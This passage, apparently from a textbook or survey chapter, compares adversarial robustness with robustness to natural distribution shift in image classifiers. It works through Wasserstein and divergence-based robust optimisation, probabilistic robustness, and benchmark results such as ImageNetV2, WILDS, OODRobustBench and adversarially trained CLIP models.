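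Transport plans also quantify the limit that Dohmatob derives for every classifier. Each move counts as 0 if the threat model allows it and 1 otherwise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a plan can pair 10% of the images in one with 10% of those in the other using only moves that count as 0. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one image in each pair wrong, so its adversarial risk is at least 5%.

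### Why a natural shift is usually milder

The worst Q moves each image in the direction that does the most damage to that image. A new camera doesn't choose its changes this way. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, model a natural shift as a random change δ that is independent of the input x. The maximum then moves outside the average:

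max over allowed distributions of δ of E[ loss after adding δ ].

If every allowed δ stays inside the norm ball and leaves the label unchanged, risk under an independent shift can't exceed adversarial risk, and it can be much lower. Take the linear classifier with weights of ±0.01, and suppose the two classes are equally common and every image has a margin of 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can lower every margin by 0.96, so adversarial accuracy is 0%. But any single δ changes every image's score by the same amount, so if it lowers the margins in one class, it raises them in the other. It can therefore cause errors in only one class, and accuracy under an independent shift is at least 50%.

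Hao and colleagues find that a model's size can also affect the two kinds of robustness differently. They study regression with a simple network whose first layer is random, under shifts comparable in scale to the inputs. Adding parameters or averaging several independently trained models reduces the loss under such a shift. Hao and Zhang had earlier shown that extra parameters make closely related models more vulnerable to attacks. The results concern simplified models, but they show that a change that helps with an independent shift may not help against an attacker.

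### When images share a budget

A bound on the ∞-Wasserstein distance sets the same limit on how far each image can move. A bound on the 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, instead limits the mean distance moved, and a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, W2, limits the root mean square distance. Under a W1 or W2 bound, an attacker can leave most images unchanged and concentrate all the movement on a few.

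Suppose a model classifies every image correctly and the nearest error is always at an ℓ2 distance of 2. An attacker who can move each image by at most 0.5 causes no errors. If only the mean distance is limited to 0.5, the attacker can move a quarter of the images by 2 and cause errors on 25%. If the root mean square distance is limited to 0.5, the mean squared distance can be at most 0.25. Each error requires a squared distance of 4, so the attacker can cause errors on 6.25% of the images.

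For the same radius, the W1 ball contains the W2 ball, which contains the W∞ ball. Adversarial risk, the worst case over the W∞ ball, is therefore the smallest of the three worst cases. No two CIFAR-10 images are more than √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart, so a W1 ball of radius 0.5 allows 0.9% of the images to be replaced with any others. If the replacements keep the original labels, some of those labels will be wrong.

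A model that resists small changes to every image also has some protection when a few images move far. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that

risk on Q ≤ adversarial risk at radius R + μ/R

whenever the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is at most μ. If the mean move is μ, at most a share μ/R of the images can move further than R. Any error on the remaining images lies within R of the original image, so adversarial risk already counts it. For example, if adversarial risk is 20% at a radius of 0.5, a shift with a mean move of 0.05 can raise the error rate to at most 30%.

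The bound is of little use for large changes to photographs. In an earlier example, shifting a white line by one pixel changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 13.9. If turning the old images into the new ones meant moving them even a tenth of that distance on average, μ/R would be 2.8. The upper bound on the error rate would then be more than 100%, which gives no information.

### Charging the attacker for distance

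Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball looks harder than attacking one image at a time, because the images compete for the same budget. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid this by charging the attacker a price γ per unit of squared distance. For each image, the attacker now looks for

φ(x) = max over x′ of [ ℓ(h(x′), y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ].

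This resembles the cost that spammers face in the model of Dalvi and colleagues. The price separates the images again, because the best move for one no longer depends on the others. A duality theorem connects it to a W2 ball of radius r:

max over Q with W2(P, Q) ≤ r of E_Q[ ℓ ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of ( γr² + E_P[ φ(x) ] ).

In the earlier example, a penalty coefficient of 1/4 gives a move of 2 a penalty of 1/4 × 2² = 1, which equals the attacker's gain from an error. The attacker therefore gains nothing on balance, so φ(x) = 0, and the formula gives 1/4 × 0.5² = 6.25%, as before.

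Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions. Adversarial training is the case where the set is a W∞ ball. Sinha and colleagues instead fix a penalty per unit of change to an image and train on the altered images. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is high enough, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak, so gradient steps reliably find the worst change. PGD has no such guarantee in an ordinary network. Because the guarantee requires a high penalty, it covers only small amounts of robustness. It also excludes networks with the common ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly.

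On MNIST, the search had a single peak for 98% of the training images. The resulting network resisted small attacks at least as well as networks trained on PGD, but did worse against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, much like other adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the worst loss for new data, but warn that it may be too loose for security-critical applications.

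### Reweighting the data instead of moving it

Other DRO methods leave the images unchanged and vary only their probabilities. They use a divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler or χ² divergence, instead of a Wasserstein distance. The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over P, where w is the factor by which an image's probability changes.

Suppose that a model misclassifies 5% of the images and the χ² divergence may be at most 0.25. The worst reweighting makes each misclassified image 3.2 times as common, which raises the error rate to

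0.05 + √(0.25 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 15.9%.

A divergence ball contains only reweighted versions of the available data, so if the model classifies every available image correctly, no distribution in the ball can produce an error. This makes a divergence ball suitable for changes in the mix of known cases. Worst-group training applies the same idea to whole groups. Sinha and colleagues point out that a Wasserstein ball can also include inputs that don't occur in the original data.

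The choice of distance can decide which of two models is more robust. In the table, model A classifies every image correctly but has an error at a distance of 2 from each one. Model B misclassifies 5% of the images, and the rest are at a distance of 10 from an error.

| Allowed shift | Worst error rate, model A | Worst error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| No image moves by more than 0.5 (W∞) | 0% | 5% |
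| Root mean square move of at most 0.5 (W2) | 6.25% | 5.25% |
| Mean move of at most 0.5 (W1) | 25% | 10% |
| Reweighting with a χ² divergence of at most 0.25 | 0% | 15.9% |

A developer can also allow every distribution with a given mean and covariance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, includes a classical result by Marshall and Olkin for this case. Suppose a change to an image has mean zero and standard deviation σ in every direction. The highest possible probability that it crosses a flat boundary at distance d is then 1/(1 + (d/σ)²). With σ = 0.1 and d = 0.23, this is about 16%, compared with 1% for Gaussian noise. A low error rate in Gaussian noise thus depends largely on the shape of the distribution, which makes large changes in any one direction rare.

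### A sliding scale inside the perturbation set

Another way to interpolate is to keep the perturbation set and change how the losses inside it are summarised. Rice and colleagues choose a distribution μ over the allowed changes, such as the uniform distribution on a norm ball, and define the q-norm of the loss as

( E over δ from μ of [ ℓ(h(x + δ), y)^q ] )^(1/q).

One intermediate measure takes the q-norm of the loss over random changes to each image, then averages the results over the test images. With q = 1, it is the mean loss under random changes. A higher q gives the largest losses more influence, and as q goes to infinity, the q-norm for each image approaches that image's maximum loss. This q is unrelated to the norm that defines the ball of allowed changes.

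Suppose that the loss is 10 on 0.1% of the allowed changes and 0 on the rest.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean (q = 1) | 0.01 |
| q = 2 | 0.32 |
| q = 10 | 5.0 |
| q = 100 | 9.3 |
| Maximum (q = ∞) | 10 |

A model with a loss of 0.5 everywhere would score 0.5 at every q, so it would be better than the model in the table only when q is above about 2.3. The scores also depend on the size of the bad region. If that region made up only one part in 10³⁰ of the ball, the value at q = 10 would be 0.01 instead of 5.0, although the maximum would still be 10.

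Rice and colleagues measured these norms for CIFAR-10 networks in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. The last column uses the highest loss that PGD found.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

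The ordinary network's loss is 40 times as high under attacks as under random changes, while the PGD-trained network's loss is not quite twice as high. Training on random changes gives the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and PGD training gives the lowest from q = 100 up. A developer who looked only at the two ends of the scale would miss that the PGD-trained network already beats the ordinary one at q = 10.

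### Why random sampling underestimates high q

A simple way to estimate a q-norm is to draw random changes, average their losses raised to the power q, and take the qth root. This works at q = 1 but fails when rare, large losses determine the answer. In the example with a bad region of 0.1%, 500 random changes miss the region 61% of the time, and the estimate is then 0 at every q. Even at high q, the estimate can't exceed the largest loss in the sample.

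Rice and colleagues therefore use path sampling. They start with random changes and gradually favour those with a higher loss, drawing δ with probability proportional to ℓ^t × μ(δ) as t rises from 0 to q. Each draw starts from the last one and follows the gradient of the loss with some randomness, reflecting off the boundary of the norm ball. They estimate the q-norm as the geometric mean of the losses from all the draws. This works because the logarithm of the q-norm equals the average of log ℓ over these distributions, with t spread evenly between 0 and q.

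For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at q = 1,000, plain sampling gave 1.216 and path sampling gave 4.991. The path sampling estimate may still be too low because it used only 50 samples per image, so part of the gap between it and PGD's 18.142 could be estimation error.

Plain sampling does much better when a few numbers are enough to describe the perturbation set. For flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, it gave 3.865 at q = 1,000, which is 69% of the highest observed loss of 5.625. The corresponding share in the ℓ∞ ball is only 7%.

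Training on the q-norm is possible but takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, a network trained with path sampling at q = 1,000 had a loss of 1.646 under PGD, compared with 3.488 for one trained with plain sampling and a similar amount of computation. A network trained directly on PGD had a loss of 0.270. On CIFAR-10, training on the q-norm was difficult because it needed so many samples.

### Ignoring a small share of the perturbations

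A value such as q = 100 has no simple meaning. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead let the developer state what share of perturbations, ρ, may go wrong. Under the zero-one loss, an image counts as an error only if the model misclassifies more than that share:

probabilistic risk = P( share of allowed changes that cause an error > ρ ).

With ρ = 1%, an image passes if the model is right on at least 99% of the changes, even if an attacker can find a change that makes it wrong. For a general loss, the measure is the lowest value that the loss exceeds on no more than a fraction ρ of the changes. In the example with a loss of 10 on 0.1% of changes, the measure is 0 when ρ is 1% and 10 when ρ is 0.05%.

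This sudden jump makes the measure hard to train on. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that here equals the mean loss over the worst share ρ of changes. In the example, with ρ = 1%, a tenth of the worst changes have a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 0, so the CVaR is 1. The CVaR is never lower than the measure it replaces, and it rises from the mean to the maximum as ρ falls from 100% towards zero. The developer can estimate it from random changes, without running an attack, by finding a cut-off for the highest losses, and can then train on the changes above that cut-off.

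The appeal of probabilistic robustness is that ordinary accuracy need not fall much. Robey and colleagues prove this for two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 ball. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the best probabilistic risk of a linear classifier and the best ordinary error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. When ρ = 0, which requires robustness to practically every change, the gap doesn't vanish.

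The geometry of the half-space example explains this, and it also limits how useful the guarantee is. In 3,072 dimensions, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move an image at least about 24 times as far towards a flat boundary as 99% of random changes in the same ball. A guarantee that ignores the other 1% therefore leaves out nearly everything an attacker would do.

The CIFAR-10 results, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, show the same problem. DALE is another form of adversarial training.

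| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Images where the model is right on at least 99% of changes | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistically robust network does best on the measure it was designed for, with a lead of 5.65 points in the table, though Robey and colleagues describe it as more than six. It also loses hardly any ordinary accuracy. Yet PGD makes it misclassify almost every image, and at least 87.8% of the test images pass the 99% test but are misclassified under attack. An attacker searches for the 1% of changes that the test ignores instead of drawing changes at random, so passing the test gives little protection against anyone who can run such a search.

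That objection matters only if someone is searching for errors. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, associate worst-case robustness with security and average-case robustness with understanding and debugging a model. They compare an image where the model makes errors on 1% of nearby inputs to one where it makes errors on 99%. Adversarial robustness treats both as failures, but a developer looking for unreliable predictions would want to tell them apart. The share of errors also matters when an attacker can try only a few random changes.

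Measuring even this share by sampling takes a lot of computation. Han and colleagues report that estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks need about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to stabilize. They avoid most of this work by treating the boundaries between classes as flat near the image, which extends the half-space formula to more than two classes. The approximation gets worse as the noise grows and the boundaries curve, so they also develop a version for larger noise.

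### Setting a target loss instead of a radius

DRO requires the developer to choose a radius before knowing how far the data will shift. Robust satisficing starts from an acceptable loss, τ, instead. It looks for the model with the smallest k such that, for every distribution Q,

E_Q[ ℓ ] ≤ τ + k × distance(P, Q).

The number k is the model's fragility, the rate at which its loss may rise above the target as Q moves away from P. The guarantee covers every distribution Q but weakens with distance from P. Raising the target can lower k. For example, suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 that rises by 1 per unit of distance, and another has a loss of 0.3 that rises by 0.4. With τ = 0.25, only the first model qualifies. With τ = 0.3, both qualify, and satisficing selects the second because its loss rises more slowly. DRO would select the second model once the radius exceeds 0.17.

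The penalty method of Sinha and colleagues implies a guarantee of this form. Their duality result gives E_Q[ ℓ ] ≤ E_P[ φ(x) ] + γ × W2(P, Q)² for every Q, so γ corresponds to k, although the distance is squared.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare DRO and satisficing by their excess loss on the distribution the model actually meets (the target), rather than on the worst one in a set. For ordinary training, their upper bound contains a term L × D, where D is the W1 distance between the training and target distributions and L limits how fast the loss can change with the input. For DRO, the bound replaces D with the distance from the edge of the ball to the target, which is zero if the ball contains the target. For satisficing, it keeps D but replaces L with the smaller number k.

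With L = 1, a DRO radius of 0.3 and k = 0.4, the terms are as follows.

| Actual shift D | Ordinary training | DRO | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

For both robust methods, the upper bound on excess loss also includes a penalty that grows with the amount of robustness requested, so a larger radius or a higher target raises the bound. Because these are only upper bounds, a method with a lower bound may still do worse on a particular shift.

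Li and colleagues conclude that DRO does better than satisficing when the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the developer can use the size to set the radius. Satisficing can do better when the developer knows the direction but has badly underestimated the size. Without any information about the shift, the developer has no principled way to choose the setting for either method.

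Their experiments concern stock and ordering decisions, not image classifiers. In one, a company orders goods for several sites before demand rises by an unknown amount, then must move stock or place emergency orders if it runs short. When early orders were cheap and the company had greatly underestimated the rise in demand, satisficing cost less in total than DRO. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO was cheaper when the company had overestimated the rise.

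## Does robustness to attacks carry over to natural distribution shift?

Distributionally robust methods protect a model against every distribution in a specified set, but no one can specify in advance all the natural shifts a model will encounter, such as changes in photographs as people buy new cameras. Researchers therefore measure robustness to natural shift by testing models on newly collected data. If robustness to attacks carried over, models that withstand PGD attacks would do better on the new data than other models with the same accuracy on the original test data.

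### How researchers test natural shift

In *Deep Learning*, a talk about both kinds of shift, Carlini gives the example of someone who photographs a dog on the street and runs a network on the picture to learn the dog's breed. The usual test instead gives the network a random dog picture from ImageNet's test set.

Newer test sets are closer to real use. They keep the labels a model was trained on, so researchers can test it without retraining. The last three sets in the table come from WILDS, a collection of distribution shifts from practical applications.

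| Test set | Contents | Source of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test images with 15 common corruptions at five levels | Synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital effects |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | Small, unintended differences in collection |
| ObjectNet | Objects from 113 ImageNet classes in many different scenes | Unusual settings |
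| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong | Selection of difficult images |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | Artistic style |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, YTBB-Robust | Neighbouring frames from videos | Small movements |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in new places |
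| Camelyon17-WILDS | Tissue samples from breast cancer patients | A new hospital |

Models do worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test set, although its makers tried to reproduce ImageNet exactly. People classify both sets about equally well, so the new images aren't simply harder. Further gains on the old set also carry over reliably to the new one. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old set, those gains should bring little improvement on the new one, so tuning doesn't seem to explain the drop either.

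ImageNet-A is a partial exception to the rule that a natural shift doesn't depend on the model. It contains only images that ResNet-50 networks misclassified, but the same images are used to test every model. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A low score therefore partly reflects mistakes that a model shares with ResNet-50. People classify about 90% of the images correctly.

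### Effective and relative robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue that a measure of robustness should control for accuracy on ordinary data. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary data to 75% on shifted data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first only five, but the second is still more accurate on the shifted data.

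They first plot the accuracy of many ordinarily trained models on the two test sets and fit a line, after stretching both axes with a logit transform. The line gives a function β, the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. With acc₁ for accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted one, effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

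If the line predicts 66% for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 77% for one with 90%, then the first model in the example has a ρ of +9 points and the second has a ρ of −1 point.

A method can raise ρ and still make a model worse. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe how replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses can do this. On a two-label task, the line might predict 87.5% accuracy on shifted data for a model with 95% ordinary accuracy, and 66.2% for a model with 72.5%. If a model on the line with 95% ordinary accuracy answers half of its inputs with a coin toss, its ordinary accuracy drops to 72.5% and its shifted accuracy drops from 87.5% to 68.75%. Its ρ rises from zero to about 2.5 points, even though it is now less accurate on both ordinary and shifted data.

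Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which compares a modified model f′ with the original f on the shifted data:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

For the coin-tossing model, τ is −18.75 points. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

### Many natural shifts follow a line, but attacks don't

Effective robustness is informative only if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. Miller and colleagues tested whether it does, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks. They transformed both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the function that also appears in the half-space formula, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

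| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of the test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from another source | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
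| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On several of these shifts, changing a network's size, training time or number of training images only moved it along the same line. The trend also held on FMoW, where shifted accuracy is the accuracy on the worst-performing region, so using a worst-case measure doesn't necessarily break the trend.

A simple model explains how a line can arise. Suppose the inputs in two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The shift multiplies the means by α and the standard deviation by γ. It also moves the two means by a distance b in opposite directions, along a line given by a vector Δ of length 1. For a linear classifier with weights θ, also of length 1,

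Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + b(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

The first term on the right is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how closely Δ aligns with the classifier's weights. If Δ is a random direction chosen independently of the classifier, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions, so the second term is nearly zero.

An attacker who knows the weights can choose Δ = −θ instead. With α = 0.7, γ = 1 and b = 2σ, a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy is typically 87% to 88% accurate under a random shift but only 20% accurate under the attack. The same attack may do little damage to a second classifier that is just as accurate but has very different weights, in which case ordinary accuracy no longer predicts accuracy under the shift.

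Miller and colleagues point out that the accuracy of real networks under ℓ∞ attacks doesn't follow a line either, because ordinary training gives almost no robustness while several other methods give a substantial amount. On RobustBench, for example, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and the top-ranked one differ by about one percentage point in ordinary accuracy but by more than 70 in robust accuracy.

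Some shifts without an attacker also depart from the trend. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 does, and under the simple model this may be because noise that is independent in every pixel changes the relative amount of variation in different directions. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals had accuracies on the new one ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

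*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) finds a similar spread among 17 robot-control policies, most of which are large pretrained models that take camera images and written instructions. Its shifts, which include moving an object or interrupting the camera while the robot is working, lower the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Five policies succeed in more than 97% of ordinary trials, but their success rates under these shifts range from 64.6% to 81.8%. When ordinary scores are that close, they are little help in predicting which policy will cope best with a shift.

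### Taori's comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to see whether robustness to synthetic shifts predicts robustness to natural ones. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 that used adversarial training or another method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

Among the models not trained in the ordinary way, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The correlation between loss of accuracy under PGD and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, which is practically none. Other natural shifts gave similar results. The attacks were fairly weak, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and ℓ2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, so the result isn't due to perturbations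 too large for most models to resist.

These correlations are low partly because there was little effective robustness to predict. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness (ρ) ranged only from about −1 to 2 points, whereas on corrupted images it reached almost 20. The low correlations don't establish whether synthetic robustness would predict larger natural gains, but they show that models with large synthetic gains had hardly any under natural shift.

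Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly with robustness to the dataset shifts than average robustness over all corruptions did. Yet models trained on brighter or blurred images didn't gain substantial effective robustness on those shifts, so a developer can't assume that training on a corruption that predicts natural robustness will improve it.

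More training data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and unreliable. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images had a ρ of 1.5. One network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had a ρ of 1.1, losing 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection had a ρ of −0.23.

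Results on ImageNet-R were very different. A network that combined PGD-style training with a layer that removes noise from its internal features had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7, so it was also more accurate on ImageNet-R than its ordinary counterpart. A model trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples as additional training images, had a ρ of 7.5 points and the highest accuracy of any model without extra data, at 57.8%. Attacks during training may reduce a network's reliance on fine texture, which drawings often lack. But the first network's noise-removing layer may also have contributed, and models trained on more data still had the largest effective robustness, up to 29.1 points.

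### Video frames as a natural worst case

The adversarially trained models also had an advantage on video. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust start from 1,109 and 2,530 anchor frames. The test groups each anchor with up to ten frames on each side that look much the same to a person. The model passes only if it classifies every frame in the group correctly.

If N(x) is the group of frames around an anchor x, the error rate is

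E_P[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(h(x′), y) ],

where ℓ is the zero-one loss. This is the formula for adversarial risk with N(x) in place of the altered images that an attacker could make. The frame that counts depends on the model, as the worst perturbation does, but ordinary movement produced all the candidates. Since there are at most 21 frames in a group, researchers can find the exact maximum by testing each one. The same frames could also give an average-case score, if the test took the mean accuracy over each group.

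For the video datasets ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, Taori and colleagues defined β as the accuracy expected under shift, given a model's accuracy on anchor frames alone. Models adversarially trained within a norm ball exceeded β by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust (effective robustness, ρ). However, their accuracy under shift was lower than that of the same models without adversarial training, with an average difference of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust (relative robustness, τ).

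An invented example shows how ρ can be positive while τ is negative. Suppose an ordinary model gets 75% of the anchors and 60% of the complete groups right, and adversarial training changes these figures to 60% and 51.5%. If models with 60% accuracy on anchors normally get 44.8% of the groups right, ρ is 6.7 points and τ is −8.5. The adversarially trained model's answers change less from frame to frame, but it makes so many more errors on the anchors that the ordinary model is still the better choice.

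Of all the synthetic measures, robustness in a norm ball correlated best with these video tests. The tests resemble attacks in two ways, because neighbouring frames are like small perturbations of each other and each group of frames is scored on its worst frame. The published results don't separate the effects of these two similarities. Comparing the worst-frame score with the mean score on the same groups would show how much scoring on the worst frame matters.

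### Attacks on images that have already shifted

A deployed model can also face both problems at once, for example when an attacker alters an image from a new camera. The relevant risk is then E_Q[ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ], where the attack is applied to images from the shifted distribution Q. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured this for 706 models trained to be robust, using 60,700 adversarial evaluations.

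The benchmark covers 23 dataset shifts: four natural test sets for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet, and 15 common corruptions. It also tests each model on ordinary images against six attacks outside its training threat model: one with a larger budget, one with a different norm, one that recolours the image, one that warps it, and two limited by perceptual distance. The table gives the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points.

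| Training threat model | Dataset shift | Unseen attacks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The averages combine shifts with very different effects. In the first setting, robust accuracy fell by 38 points on CIFAR10-R, a set of artistic renditions, 32 on images with changed contrast and 30 on images with fog. One training method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with nine for the average model.

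Robust accuracy on ordinary images predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones, with an R² above 0.9 for most dataset shifts. On CIFAR-10, however, neither ordinary accuracy nor robust accuracy predicts the other on shifted images. Each kind of accuracy carries over to new data largely independently of the other.

| CIFAR-10 model | Ordinary accuracy | Same, after dataset shift | Robust accuracy | Same, after dataset shift |
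|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| PGD training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| PLAT, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CARD-Deck, WideResNet-18-2 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

CARD-Deck and PLAT, two leading methods for handling common corruptions, have the best accuracy on shifted images but almost no resistance to attacks, so neither kind of robustness brings the other. After the shift, the most robust model keeps 82% of its ordinary accuracy but only 63% of its accuracy under attack.

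*OODRobustBench* also warns of diminishing returns, because the most robust models lose the most points under distribution shift. The least robust model in its main table loses 18 points, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%, while the best model loses 26.3. But the least robust model keeps a smaller share of its robust accuracy, only 58%. Between these two models, ten extra points of robust accuracy on ordinary images come with about seven on shifted ones, but on ImageNet with fog, ten extra points bring only about one.

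Extending the fitted lines to perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images gives projected ceilings under dataset shift of 66% for ℓ∞ and 71% for ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, and 43% on ImageNet. These projections assume that the trend continues far beyond existing models. They show where current methods are heading, and a new method could exceed them. Extra data and newer architectures raised robust accuracy on shifted images, but most methods in the comparison did little to beat the trend. One model that combined adversarial training with a method for natural shift did worse than plain PGD training.

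### Why so little carries over

A low adversarial risk guarantees a low risk on Q if one can turn P into Q without moving any image by more than ε. Most natural shifts move images much further than that. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full scale changes each value by 25.5/255, more than six times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. An ObjectNet picture of a chair lying on a bed is a different photograph rather than a slightly altered ImageNet picture of a chair.

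Adversarial training can still help with shifts outside the perturbation ball by changing what a network learns, as it seems to on ImageNet-R, but it isn't guaranteed to. It also usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and if the model follows the linear trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy, its accuracy on the shifted data falls too.

The choice of perturbation set seems to matter more here than training on the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that training on the worst natural changes a generative model can produce improved accuracy by up to 20 to 30 percentage points over the best classifiers trained against norm-bounded perturbations, on tasks with difficult natural conditions. It also helped when the variation was stronger than in the training data.

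But the developer has to know which variation to expect and have data to learn it from. Carlini ends his talk with similar advice, recommending more training data and saying three times in a row to train on the distribution shift one cares about.

### Does the pattern hold for large pretrained models?

Most of the models in these comparisons were trained only on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images. It classifies a photograph by finding the description that fits it best, such as "a photo of a dog", and needs no further training on ImageNet. It is much more accurate than earlier networks under natural shifts, but adversarial perturbations of the usual size still cause it to misclassify images.

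Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared CLIP with adversarially trained versions. FARE and TeCoA are finished CLIP networks that were briefly trained further on attacked ImageNet pictures. ΔCLIP was trained with attacks throughout its initial training, on the DataComp-1B collection. OpenCLIP, like CLIP, had no adversarial training. All figures are percentages, and the budgets in the first column are those used in training.

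| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet under ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5 | 69.8 | 87.8 | 68.9 | 70.8 | Not given |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 17.4 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 80.2 | 43.9 | 23.7 | 35.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 80.1 | 47.6 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 19.8 | 42.5 |
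| OpenCLIP | 72.8 | 65.4 | 84.9 | 59.9 | 46.5 | Not given |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 66.7 | 91.3 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 60.0 |

(A version of CLIP that takes larger images scored 0% under the attack on every one of these test sets.)

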